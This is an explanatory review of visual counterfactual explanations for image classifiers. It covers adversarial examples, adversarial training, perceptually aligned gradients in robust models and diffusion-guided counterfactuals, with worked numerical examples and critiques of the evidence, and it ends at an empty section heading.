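# Visual counterfactual explanations generated with adversarially robust classifiers

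## What is a visual counterfactual explanation, and why does it fail on an ordinary classifier?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A visual counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, is an altered copy of an image that looks natural and stays close to the original, but that the classifier assigns to a different class chosen in advance, called the target class. People use counterfactuals to find out which features a classifier relies on, and in particular whether it has learned the wrong ones.

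*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, labels a picture "cougar", and the researchers ask what would have to change for the label to become "cheetah". Their method returns the same photograph with changes mainly to the animal. This kind of explanation imitates ordinary speech, as when someone says that a horse would be a zebra if it had black and white stripes (an example from *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022).

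The more familiar saliency map colours the pixels of the original by how strongly the output depends on them. For the horse, it might highlight the flank, but the reader would still have to guess whether the flank's colour, texture or outline mattered. A counterfactual shows a specific change, such as stripes on the flank. It is also an image, so anyone can feed it back to the classifier and see the answer change. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, count this "operational meaning" as the main advantage over explanations that only mark pixels.

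### The objective

The usual formula comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Let x be the original input, x′ the changed copy, f(x′) the model's output for the copy, y′ the output one would like to see, and d a distance. Then one looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is a loss that shrinks as the output approaches the desired one. The second is the distance between the copy and the original, and λ sets how much the loss counts relative to that distance. Wachter and colleagues raise λ step by step until the output is near enough to y′. Only the input changes, while the model's weights stay fixed. Later work on images mostly uses the negative log-probability of the target class as the loss and puts the coefficient on the distance instead, which expresses the same trade-off.

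A value of λ means little to a person looking at pictures. Both Boreiko and colleagues and the 2020 paper by Augustin and colleagues therefore use a version with a budget:

maximise log p(target class | x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and every pixel value between 0 and 1.

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, and the images within that limit form a "ball" around the original. The choice of distance determines which images are in the ball. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, the l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value.

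Augustin and colleagues (2022) require three properties of a visual counterfactual explanation. Validity means that the classifier assigns the copy to the target class with high probability. Closeness means that little else changes, so the animal may change but the background should stay the same. Realism means that the result looks like a natural image. The formulas above include validity and closeness, but neither includes realism.

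The omission did little harm in the original setting. One of the models that Wachter and colleagues explained predicts law students' first-year grades from three inputs: race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. Changing the exam score slightly still gives a possible score. A photograph has a hundred thousand inputs or more, and almost every combination of values gives an image that no camera would produce.

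### The same search finds adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, even though its true class stays the same. In a "targeted" attack, the attacker also chooses in advance which wrong class the classifier should predict, and the problem is then exactly the budgeted formula above. Wachter and colleagues described an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips an image's predicted class as "a counterfactual by a different name". They also warned that a counterfactual for an image has to come from a possible world as well as a close one, and that more research was needed before anyone could rely on such explanations for natural images.

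A visual counterfactual differs from an adversarial example in how a person judges the change to the image, and the optimiser has no access to that judgement. On ordinary classifiers it produces adversarial examples. In 2020 Augustin and colleagues ran the search on a normally trained network and got very high confidence in the target class almost immediately, while the image gained only high-frequency noise. Boreiko and colleagues also got high confidence on an ordinary ResNet50, a standard image network, with no features of the target class in the image.

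Why should noise be such an easy way to win? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs nothing more than a weighted sum, and it is worth doing with numbers. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour channels it has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Let the classifier's score for "zebra" be the sum of all values, each multiplied by its own weight, and let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. Now raise each value with a positive weight by 1/255 and lower each value with a negative weight by 1/255. That is the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and nobody will see it. Each value adds 0.01 × 1/255 to the score, and together they add

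150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the score is the log-odds of "zebra", raising it from −3 to 2.9 raises the probability from under 5% to almost 95%. The change to the image has an l-infinity norm of 1/255 and an l2 norm of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5.

Random noise of the same size, with each value going up or down by coin toss, typically moves the score by only about 0.015, because the contributions cancel. The attack is nearly 400 times as effective only because every sign is right. A visible change can raise the score by about the same 5.9 if it drives every value in a 14 by 14 pixel patch from one end of its range to the other, in the direction that raises the score. Its l1 norm is about the same as the attack's, but its l2 norm is 24 instead of 1.5. An optimiser with a limit on the l2 norm will therefore always spread the change thinly over the whole image.

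Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack that changed every pixel value by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, and the pattern of changes had no visible relation to 3s or 7s.

The linear account is probably incomplete. It seems to imply that every linear classifier has the weakness and that it worsens as the number of inputs grows, but *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites work that built a counterexample to both. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the effect in the sum above depends on the total size of the weights, and a model whose weights shrink as inputs are added avoids it. Real networks are also nonlinear. Still, the linear example above shows that a search can satisfy validity and closeness completely without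 drawing a single stripe.

### Input gradients and adversarial training

A network has no fixed weight per pixel, so an attacker uses the input gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the output changes when only that pixel changes. In the linear example the gradient is the list of weights, but in a network it differs from image to image and is computed with one backward pass. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that researchers also read this gradient as a saliency map, a popular form of explanation. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes a small step along the gradient, moves the image back into the ball if it has left it, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

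Adversarial training turns this attack into a lesson. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a min-max problem. Write θ for the network's weights, L for its loss on an image x with correct label y, and δ for a change within the budget:

minimise over θ the average, over the training data, of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

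The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked image instead of the clean one. Training with random noise is much less effective, as the coin-toss comparison suggests. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network for handwritten digits misread 89.4% of attacked images. The figure was 86.2% after training with random noise, and 17.9% for a network of the same kind trained on attacked images.

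The result is an adversarially robust classifier, one whose decisions largely withstand the worst change within a stated budget. The robustness is partial, and accuracy on clean, unaltered images drops. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Augustin and colleagues reported in 2020 that a plain network classified 96.2% of clean images correctly but none under attack with an l2 budget of 0.5. Adversarial training at that budget gave 90.8% on clean images and 70.4% under attack. With a hundred classes instead of ten, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 81.5% to 70.6%. Halving the training budget on CIFAR-10 gave 94.0% on clean images and 65.0% under attack, so less clean accuracy was lost but the network was less robust. On ImageNet, a robust ResNet50 that Boreiko and colleagues tested classified 57.9% of clean images correctly, and 45.7% under attacks of l2 length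 up to 2, which is a little longer than the invisible change in the worked example.

### Diffusion models, the score and FID

The other remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and adds an image prior, which is anything that keeps the picture natural. The most important image prior is the diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two processes running in opposite directions. The first needs no learning and mixes a training image with more and more random noise until only noise remains. The second is a network that learns to reverse the first. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) popularized a version in which the network takes a noisy image and its noise level and estimates the noise. To generate a picture, one starts from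 pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the estimated noise, often hundreds of times.

In this way the network learns, up to a scaling factor, the score of the data distribution (unrelated to the "zebra" score above). If p(x) is a density that is high where natural images are common and low where they are rare, the score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p(x). It points in the direction in which the log density grows the most, as Song and Ermon (2019) explain in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the score at x is −x, so at 2 it is −2, which points back towards the middle. For images, it points towards pictures that look real. However, natural images seem to lie on a data manifold, a thin region within the space of all possible pixel arrays, and off that region there is no density to take a gradient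 of. Song and Ermon therefore blurred the distribution with noise of several strengths and learned a score for each.

The score makes it easy to write down how a classifier can steer a generator. By Bayes' rule, for a class c,

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x).

The first term on the right is the image prior and the second is the classifier's input gradient. In practice, people multiply the second term by a number that sets its influence. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used this "classifier guidance" only as a tool for generating better images. A counterfactual is used to study the classifier itself, so it matters a good deal whether the stripes came from the prior or from the classifier's gradient.

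Researchers usually measure realism by the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They pass a set of generated images and a set of real ones through a trained network called Inception, summarise each set's features by their mean and covariance, and compute the distance between the two bell-shaped distributions with those means and covariances. A lower FID is better, and Dhariwal and Nichol reached 4.59 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Such values can't be compared with those for counterfactuals, because, as Boreiko and colleagues warn, a method that returned the original photograph unchanged would get the best FID of all. They therefore also start from unusual images outside the normal data, where returning the original gives a worse score. FID also doesn't involve the explained classifier, the model whose decision the counterfactual is supposed to explain, so a good value is no evidence that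 the explanation is true.

### Two ways out, and what each leaves open

One can avoid the noise by explaining a classifier that resists it or by adding an image prior that rules it out. Both remedies raise the question of faithfulness, the degree to which the explained classifier itself relies on the change shown. The noise is useless as an explanation but perfectly faithful, because the ordinary classifier does respond to it. Requiring a realistic image leaves out that part of the classifier's behaviour.

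With a robust classifier, the search for a counterfactual uses only the classifier, and features of the target class appear because people can interpret the gradients of such models. But the explanation is then about the robust model. Most classifiers in use are not robust, and robust ones are less accurate. Their training also makes them insensitive to the faint patterns that influence an ordinary network, so stripes in a robust model's counterfactual are weak evidence that the ordinary model relies on stripes.

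An image prior can be used with any classifier, but the content of the image may then come from the prior rather than the classifier. To reduce this risk, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model trained without class labels. They found that the prior was not enough, because under the guidance of an ordinary classifier the image hardly changed, much as in a plain attack. They then added a second, robust classifier to help guide the generation, and the images became convincing. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) object in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that this helper confounds the result. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that when the same arrangement was tested with a random classifier, whose gradients carry no information about any class, the helper still supplied meaningful directions.

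## What is the evidence that robust classifiers have gradients people can read?

Robust classifiers can make counterfactuals alone or only help to steer them, but both methods work only if the classifier's input gradients correspond to features that people recognise. Researchers call such gradients "perceptually aligned". Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the literature uses this term for different things, and they distinguish three observations.

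When drawn as a picture, a robust model's gradient at a photograph highlights the parts that matter for the class, while an ordinary model's gradient looks like static. If one repeatedly changes an image by following the robust model's gradient towards a class, the image comes to look like a member of that class. SmoothGrad, a technique for drawing saliency maps, adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes the gradient at each copy and averages the results. The resulting map is visibly sharper than an ordinary model's single gradient.

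The difference matters because a counterfactual needs the right content in the right place. The gradient has to supply it over dozens of steps, most of them at half-changed images unlike anything in the training data. A gradient could trace the outline of a horse perfectly without adding zebra stripes, so only the second observation, about making images, supports the method directly.

### The first pictures

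*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) is mainly about why adversarial training reduces accuracy. It uses a toy problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and the strong feature agrees with it 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features is a random number with standard deviation 1, whose mean is only 0.03 in the direction of the label. One weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will use that average. If an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 away from the label, the average will usually have the wrong sign, and the classifier will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature instead, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

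If photographs resemble this toy problem, adversarial training makes a network drop many weak cues and keep the few strong ones, which are more likely to be the ones people use. To check this, Tsipras and colleagues trained ordinary and robust networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that merges similar classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". They then plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted edges and other relevant parts of the object. The researchers judged the images by eye, without a score or a panel of raters, and called the experiments "only exploratory".

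They then ran attacks with budgets far larger than those in training. The attacks had no target class and followed the gradient that raised the loss. On an ordinary network the result was a noisy version of the original image, while on a robust one it often looked like a sample from another class. Some defences appear to work only because they leave the attacker with useless gradients. These results also addressed that concern about robust models, because useless gradients would not lead to a recognisable picture of another class.

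### One classifier, many kinds of image

The following year, much the same group focused on image synthesis in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). They used one robust ResNet-50 per dataset, with default settings and no image prior, and produced all their results by raising the score of a chosen class. They picked the examples at random from the test set, which helps because readers have to judge most of the results by eye.

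To generate an image of a class from scratch, they first fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the pixels of that class's training images and drew a sample, which looks like a blur of plausible colours. From this sample they took 60 gradient steps towards the class, staying within an l2 distance of 40. The largest possible l2 distance between two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, from all black to all white, is √150,528, or about 388. A distance of 40 therefore amounts to a typical change of about 0.10 per value, or 26 of the 255 brightness steps. The limit in training was 3, or about 2 brightness steps, so the gradients remained useful at more than ten times the training distance, which the min-max objective does not guarantee. To turn photographs into other classes on Restricted ImageNet, they used a limit of 300. This barely restricts the changes, so those pictures are not evidence about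 how close the results can stay to the original photographs.

On ImageNet, the samples that Santurkar and colleagues generated with a robust classifier reached an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator, and 331.9 for real training images. This score is high when a trained network assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. But the samples' FID was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues give a convincing explanation for the mismatch. The samples are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks as well, so the network that computes the Inception Score classifies them very confidently. BigGAN, in contrast, was trained to produce images that a second network could not tell from real ones. The high Inception Score is therefore poor evidence of realism. On CIFAR-10,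 the robust classifier's Inception Score was also worse than BigGAN's, at 7.5 compared with 9.22.

The same procedure handled several other tasks. To fill in a missing patch, they minimised

L(x′, y) + λ · ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂,

where L is the loss for the correct class y and m is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The second term penalises changes outside the patch, so this is nearly the counterfactual objective from the previous section with the penalty confined to one part of the image. The filled-in patches usually looked plausible, even where they differed from the original. The method also turned crude sketches of animals into something like photographs. It sharpened low-resolution images as well, although here the measured gain over standard interpolation was tiny (a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 against 21.30). All this came from models that weren't very good at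 their actual job: the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate.

The researchers trained robust classifiers to tell horses from zebras and used them to turn images of one animal into the other. This worked with a classifier robust in the l2 norm, which added stripes, but failed with one robust in the l-infinity norm, apparently because that model had come to associate "horse" with blue sky. This failure is a defect for generating images, but it is more interesting for explanation than the successes because a counterfactual should show what the classifier has learned.

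### Does it take adversarial training?

So far all the robust models had come from adversarial training, and the effect could have been a quirk of that procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested another route to robustness, called randomized smoothing. One takes a network f, adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, and averages the outputs:

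f̂(x) = average over ε of f(x + ε), with each entry of ε drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation σ.

The smoothed classifier f̂ is robust because an attacker who moves the image by a distance that is small compared with σ can hardly change the average. The cloud of noisy copies around the new image overlaps almost completely with the old cloud. One can also prove, up to a small chance of sampling error, that no change within a certain l2 distance alters the predicted class, which nobody can do for a large adversarially trained network.

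Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images, smoothed it with σ = 0.5, and repeated the experiments of Santurkar and colleagues with the same l2 budget of 40. They estimated each gradient by averaging over 20 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad does the same averaging, so its sharper maps show the gradient of a smoothed classifier and are not really a separate phenomenon. Averaging shrinks the part of the gradient that varies randomly between copies by a factor of about √20, or 4.5, and preserves the part common to all copies.

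Features of the target class appeared, as they had with adversarial training, but the generated images often lacked overall coherence. A "solar dish", for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. At a noise level of σ = 1.00, the procedure tended to produce one instance of the target class, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class over the image. The evidence again consisted only of pictures. The researchers also chose to maximise the raw class score instead of the usual loss partly because it gave more compelling images.

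If robustness causes the effect, one might expect to need a good deal of it. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured their accuracy with and without attacks:

| Training budget | Clean images | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
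| none | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The network trained with the smallest budget lost no accuracy on clean images but failed almost completely under the stronger attack. Its gradients still appeared to follow the image as closely as those of the more robust networks, and attacks of size 32/255 made cats look like dogs and frogs look like deer. This suggests that readable gradients may require less loss of accuracy than strong robustness does, which is encouraging for counterfactuals.

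Aggarwal and colleagues added two indirect measurements. In the first, they trained networks on photographed house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits. Accuracy rose from 54.0% for the ordinary network to 76.0% with the smallest adversarial training budget, but training with a little random noise instead gave 74.7%, so this gain is weak evidence for adversarial training in particular. In the second, more relevant measurement, they trained networks to name bird species without showing them where the bird was, then used each network to draw a box around it. The ordinary network's box overlapped well enough with the true one in 60.4% of images. The smallest training budget raised this to 77.9%, but a budget four times as large raised it only to 69.9%. These results support the first observation, about highlighting, and hint that more robustness isn't always better.

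In *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Sandoval-Segura (2022) studied networks that assign a class to every pixel. He blanked out a square of 100 by 100 pixels and used the network's gradients to fill it. An ordinary network produced high-frequency patterns, while adversarially trained ones produced plausible colours and shapes, including what looked like windows on an aircraft. When used to generate a whole street scene, one adversarially trained network produced many car-like shapes with wheels and windows. Fitting a new output layer to a robust classification network was not enough to produce readable gradients.

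This is the weakest of the five studies. It shows only a few images, which the author judged by eye, and computing limits cut the adversarial training short. The model that drew the aircraft windows could barely segment images. Its average overlap with the true regions was 6.8%, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary model. The images were also less realistic than those of Santurkar and colleagues. This surprised Sandoval-Segura, because labels for every pixel ought to teach a network more about local features than one label per image.

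### What looking at the pictures cannot establish

The difference between noise and a recognisable dog is so large that nobody seriously disputes it. But judging by eye can't reliably rank two robust models. It also can't separate sensitivity to the class from sensitivity to contours in general, because a map that traces every edge in a photograph looks sensible for any class. Srinivas and colleagues note that judging by looks has already favoured saliency methods whose maps are striking but don't depend on what the model does.

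There is also a mathematical reason for caution. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) that one can change the gradients of an ordinary classifier arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, a network turns its raw class scores into probabilities by comparing them with one another, so adding the same amount to every score changes no probability. If that amount is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that form a picture of a face, every prediction stays the same, but the face appears in the gradient of every raw score.

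*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the attacks in their training depend on the gradients. That seems too strong. Those attacks normally use the probabilities, which the added face doesn't change, so the trick also works on a robust classifier's raw scores. Taking the gradient of the log-probability is safer, because the term shared by all the class scores cancels. Most of the studies above did this, but Kaur and colleagues used the gradients of raw scores. Nobody suggests that their network contained a hidden picture, but a readable gradient of a raw score doesn't by itself prove that the predictions depend on what it shows.

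Srinivas and colleagues measured how well gradients align with human perception, rather than judging this only by eye. They used the score of a diffusion model, which points towards more natural images, as a stand-in for an ideal gradient, and computed how similar each classifier's gradient was to it using LPIPS. This similarity measure is based on the features of a trained network and matches human judgements fairly well. On CIFAR-10 they trained small networks with several robust methods at many strengths, repeating the runs with ten random seeds. With each method, the similarity rose as robustness increased, peaked at an intermediate level, and then fell as the classifier became inaccurate. The similarity also rose with robustness on ImageNet. Images of the gradients were consistent with these measurements, since the gradients at both extremes of robustness looked unaligned.

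This is the best evidence that the effect is more than a selection of good pictures, but the stand-in has a weakness. By the formula for classifier guidance, the score for a class is the sum of an image prior and the classifier's own term. A gradient can thus resemble the score because it has the texture of natural images, whether or not it contains the right evidence for the class. Another experiment in the same paper gets around this. The researchers put a meaningless letter "A" next to handwritten digits and added noise either to the digit or to the letter. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter, and for a robust network the gap was much wider. Here the irrelevant part had edges as clear as the relevant one, and the robust model still largely ignored it. (The paper's explanation, that robust models become insensitive to changes leading away from natural images,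 belongs to the next section.)

### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

The early experiments used networks that are small by current standards, with a fixed list of classes. Much recent work uses encoders such as CLIP, which learns from huge collections of captioned pictures to map an image and its caption to nearby lists of numbers, called embeddings. The effect persists in such models, although the evidence that they can be used to make images is again mostly example pictures.

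In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from CLIP models, several of which had been trained on a dataset of about two billion images. Without using class labels, they fine-tuned the image encoder so that even the worst change of up to 4/255 per pixel value would leave an image's embedding close to the one the original encoder gave the clean image. They then changed a plain grey image by following the gradient until its embedding matched that of a given photograph. The original CLIP produced only adversarial noise, while the robust version produced a recognisable reconstruction of the photograph's subject. Matching the embedding of a caption instead also worked, and produced famous paintings and people that the model had memorised. The effect therefore does not require a fixed list of classes or labels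 in the robust training.

Croce and colleagues also compared the encoders with human judgement, using distances between images rather than gradients. In the test, a person sees a reference image and picks the more similar of two others. Robust fine-tuning raised one CLIP model's agreement with people from 85.1% to 91.1%, and a larger one's from 81.7% to 87.2%. For DINO, an encoder that learns without captions, the gain was under one percentage point. Any gain is notable because robust training usually lowers accuracy, but these figures are no reason to think that alignment simply grows with model size.

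The same fine-tuning can make CLIP perform worse on unaltered images. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports large drops after brief adversarial tuning on ImageNet, and avoids them by training adversarially from the start of pretraining. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) notes that earlier attempts to generate images with CLIP needed image augmentation, and infers that the gradients from a single view are not informative enough to produce realistic images.

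The broadest measurement is in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which covers 38 systems, from ordinary image classifiers to large vision-language models that answer questions about a picture in words. For each system, the researchers took a few unlabelled images, computed the gradient for the system's own answer, and measured how well an edge map of the gradient matched an edge map of the image. Ranking comparable models by this match put about 84% of pairs in the same order as testing them with actual attacks, where guessing would give 50%. Shuffling the positions of the gradient values without changing the values substantially reduced the agreement, so the agreement depends on the gradient's spatial pattern.

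The link between robustness and gradients that resemble the image thus extends to current architectures, with some reservations. The comparison included only five large vision-language models, or ten pairs, and Wang and colleagues consider a general theory connecting the two properties an open problem. Their score also depends only on edges. A gradient that traced every contour in a photograph would score well whichever class it favoured, so the result supports the observation about highlighting but does not show how well the largest models can draw a chosen class.

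## Why does robust training align gradients with human perception?

Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes in every direction, and its objective does not refer to human perception. Srinivas and colleagues attribute the gradients' alignment with perception to the training images. Natural images lie on a thin data manifold, and a classifier only has to be sensitive to changes along it to tell the classes apart. Robust training can therefore remove sensitivity to changes that lead off the manifold without making the classifier less accurate. The remaining gradient consists of changes between plausible images. The researchers prove two theorems that support this account, but they need two further hypotheses to apply it to trained networks.

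### Sensitivity on and off the manifold

Near a given image x, one can approximate the manifold by a flat surface, its tangent space. Moving within the tangent space might darken a horse's coat or turn its head slightly, while moving at right angles to it adds something no camera would record. Any random noise u is the sum of a part within the tangent space and a part at right angles to it, written u_off. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for one class. Srinivas and colleagues say that a model has relative off-manifold robustness ρ₁ if

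average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))² ≤ ρ₁.

A small ρ₁ means that the off-manifold part of the noise accounts for little of the change in the output. The second definition concerns the gradient. Write ∇_on f(x) for the part of the gradient that lies within the tangent space. A model has on-manifold gradient alignment ρ₂ if

‖∇f(x) − ∇_on f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂.

The two properties are equivalent, with ρ₁ = ρ₂, for normally distributed noise whose standard deviation σ shrinks to zero (Theorem 1). Tiny noise u changes the output by ∇f(x) · u, and the average square of this change is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. Replacing u with u_off gives σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part, and σ² cancels in the ratio.

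Suppose an image has two pixels, the manifold runs along the first axis, and the gradient is (3, 1). The off-manifold part of the gradient is (0, 1), so the alignment ratio is 1² / (3² + 1²) = 0.1. Noise (u₁, u₂) changes the output by 3u₁ + u₂, whose average square is 9σ² + σ² = 10σ². The off-manifold part of the noise, (0, u₂), changes the output by u₂, whose average square is σ². The robustness ratio is therefore σ² / 10σ² = 0.1, the same as the alignment ratio.

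The theorem is close to a restatement, but it is useful because it replaces the question of how gradients look with the question of which changes don't affect a model's output. Researchers can measure those changes without judging pictures. The theorem also shows that alignment is unlikely to arise by chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the researchers later estimate its tangent space with 128 dimensions. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 4% of its squared length in such a space, which gives a ratio of 0.96.

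The ratio doesn't measure how robust a model is overall, since a gradient of (0.03, 0.01) also has a ratio of 0.1. The theorem doesn't cover larger noise, which would require an assumption about how sharply the manifold curves.

### What the best possible classifier ignores

Why should a classifier ignore off-manifold changes at all? Srinivas and colleagues start with an ideal case, the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true distribution of images in every class. If all classes are equally common, it computes the probability of class c as p(x | c) divided by the sum of p(x | j) over all classes j. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

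∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j).

Every term on the right is a multiple of the score of some class, and these scores point along the manifold. The gradient on the left therefore does so too. (Strictly, the densities are zero off the manifold and have no gradient there, so the researchers use a slightly noisy version of the distribution.)

Theorem 2 splits an image into signal and distractor. In photographs of cats and dogs taken against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal, and the background, which is statistically independent of the label, is the distractor. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels one has to mask to make the rest of the image independent of the label. The theorem states that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold, so they are zero on the distractor.

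Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a 70% probability of "cat" and 30% of "dog". At a background pixel, both class scores have the same value, say 5, so by the formula above the gradient for "cat" is 5 − (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5) = 0. At a pixel on the ear, the scores differ, say 2 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so the gradient is 2 − (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1)) = 0.9.

The proof seems to need a slightly stronger assumption than the definition of a distractor provides. For example, in photographs of ripe and unripe fruit, if the light varies in the same way for both classes, the background is independent of the label and counts as a distractor. But the background shows the colour of the light, which the best classifier would use to correct the colour of the fruit, so the gradient there would not be zero. The theorem does hold if the background is also independent of the signal within each class,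 which is plausible for only some datasets.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the split can be trivial. In a dataset with many diverse classes, the background often correlates with the class. If a dataset mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, no single distractor distribution is independent of the label. This probably applies to ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and is the source of many counterfactuals. The signal manifold is then the data manifold, and even a perfect classifier's gradient would include the background. By this standard, the robust horse classifier that associated "horse" with blue sky may have been right, if the horses in its training photographs did stand under bluer skies.

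### From the ideal classifier to trained networks

Nobody has a Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, so extending the result to real networks requires two hypotheses. The first is that people find gradients meaningful exactly when the gradients lie on the signal manifold. This is a claim about human perception, so no theorem about classifiers could establish it. The second is that robust models are off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold.

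The researchers offer two arguments for the second hypothesis. One considers a simple form of robust training that adds a penalty on the length of the gradient to the classification loss. Because the two parts of the gradient are at right angles, the penalty splits:

loss + λ‖∇f‖² = loss + λ‖∇_on f‖² + λ‖∇_off f‖².

In the two-pixel example, the penalty is 10λ, of which 9λ comes from the on-manifold part. Training can reduce the off-manifold part to zero without changing any prediction on real images. Reducing the on-manifold part makes the classes harder to tell apart, which increases the classification loss. Training should therefore remove off-manifold sensitivity before on-manifold sensitivity, whose removal lowers accuracy.

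The other argument concerns linear models. Penalising large weights makes the learned weights a weighted sum of the training images. If those images all lie in a linear subspace, the weights do too, and changing an image at right angles to the subspace has no effect on the model's output. This argument is weak for photographs. A large collection of them usually spans the whole space of pixel values, so no direction is at right angles to the data.

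To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the gradient's length or on how much noise changes the output, with noisy images, or with l2 adversarial training. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (here 128) and reconstructs it. Then they added noise of a fixed size, either within the tangent space or at right angles to it, and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

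The researchers found three regimes. In the first, weak robustness, networks were accurate but responded more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Stronger robust training steadily reduced the response to off-manifold noise and left the response to on-manifold noise about the same, until the on-manifold response was the larger one. They call this second regime "Bayes-aligned" because the networks were still accurate and, like the ideal classifier, relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise. In the third regime, excessive robustness, even stronger training reduced the response to on-manifold noise, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients were most similar to a diffusion model's score in the Bayes-aligned regime. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, excessively robust networks also lost accuracy and similarity to the score.

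The penalty argument predicts this order, and it held for different kinds of robust training. Together these are good evidence for the role of the data manifold. The evidence for the signal manifold is weaker. An autoencoder reconstructs the background as well as the object, so its tangent space is that of the data manifold rather than the signal manifold. Only the experiment with a meaningless letter beside a handwritten digit separated signal from distractor, and it used very simple images.

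The comparison with the diffusion model has a similar gap. For the main CIFAR-10 results, the researchers summed the gradients of all ten logits (raw class scores) and compared the sum with the score of a diffusion model trained without labels. This sum may contain little evidence for any one class. They report the same pattern for single classes and a diffusion model trained with labels, which narrows the gap. It is still odd that the logits' gradients resemble the score of a density, since nobody trained the logits to describe images.

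### Reading a classifier as a density

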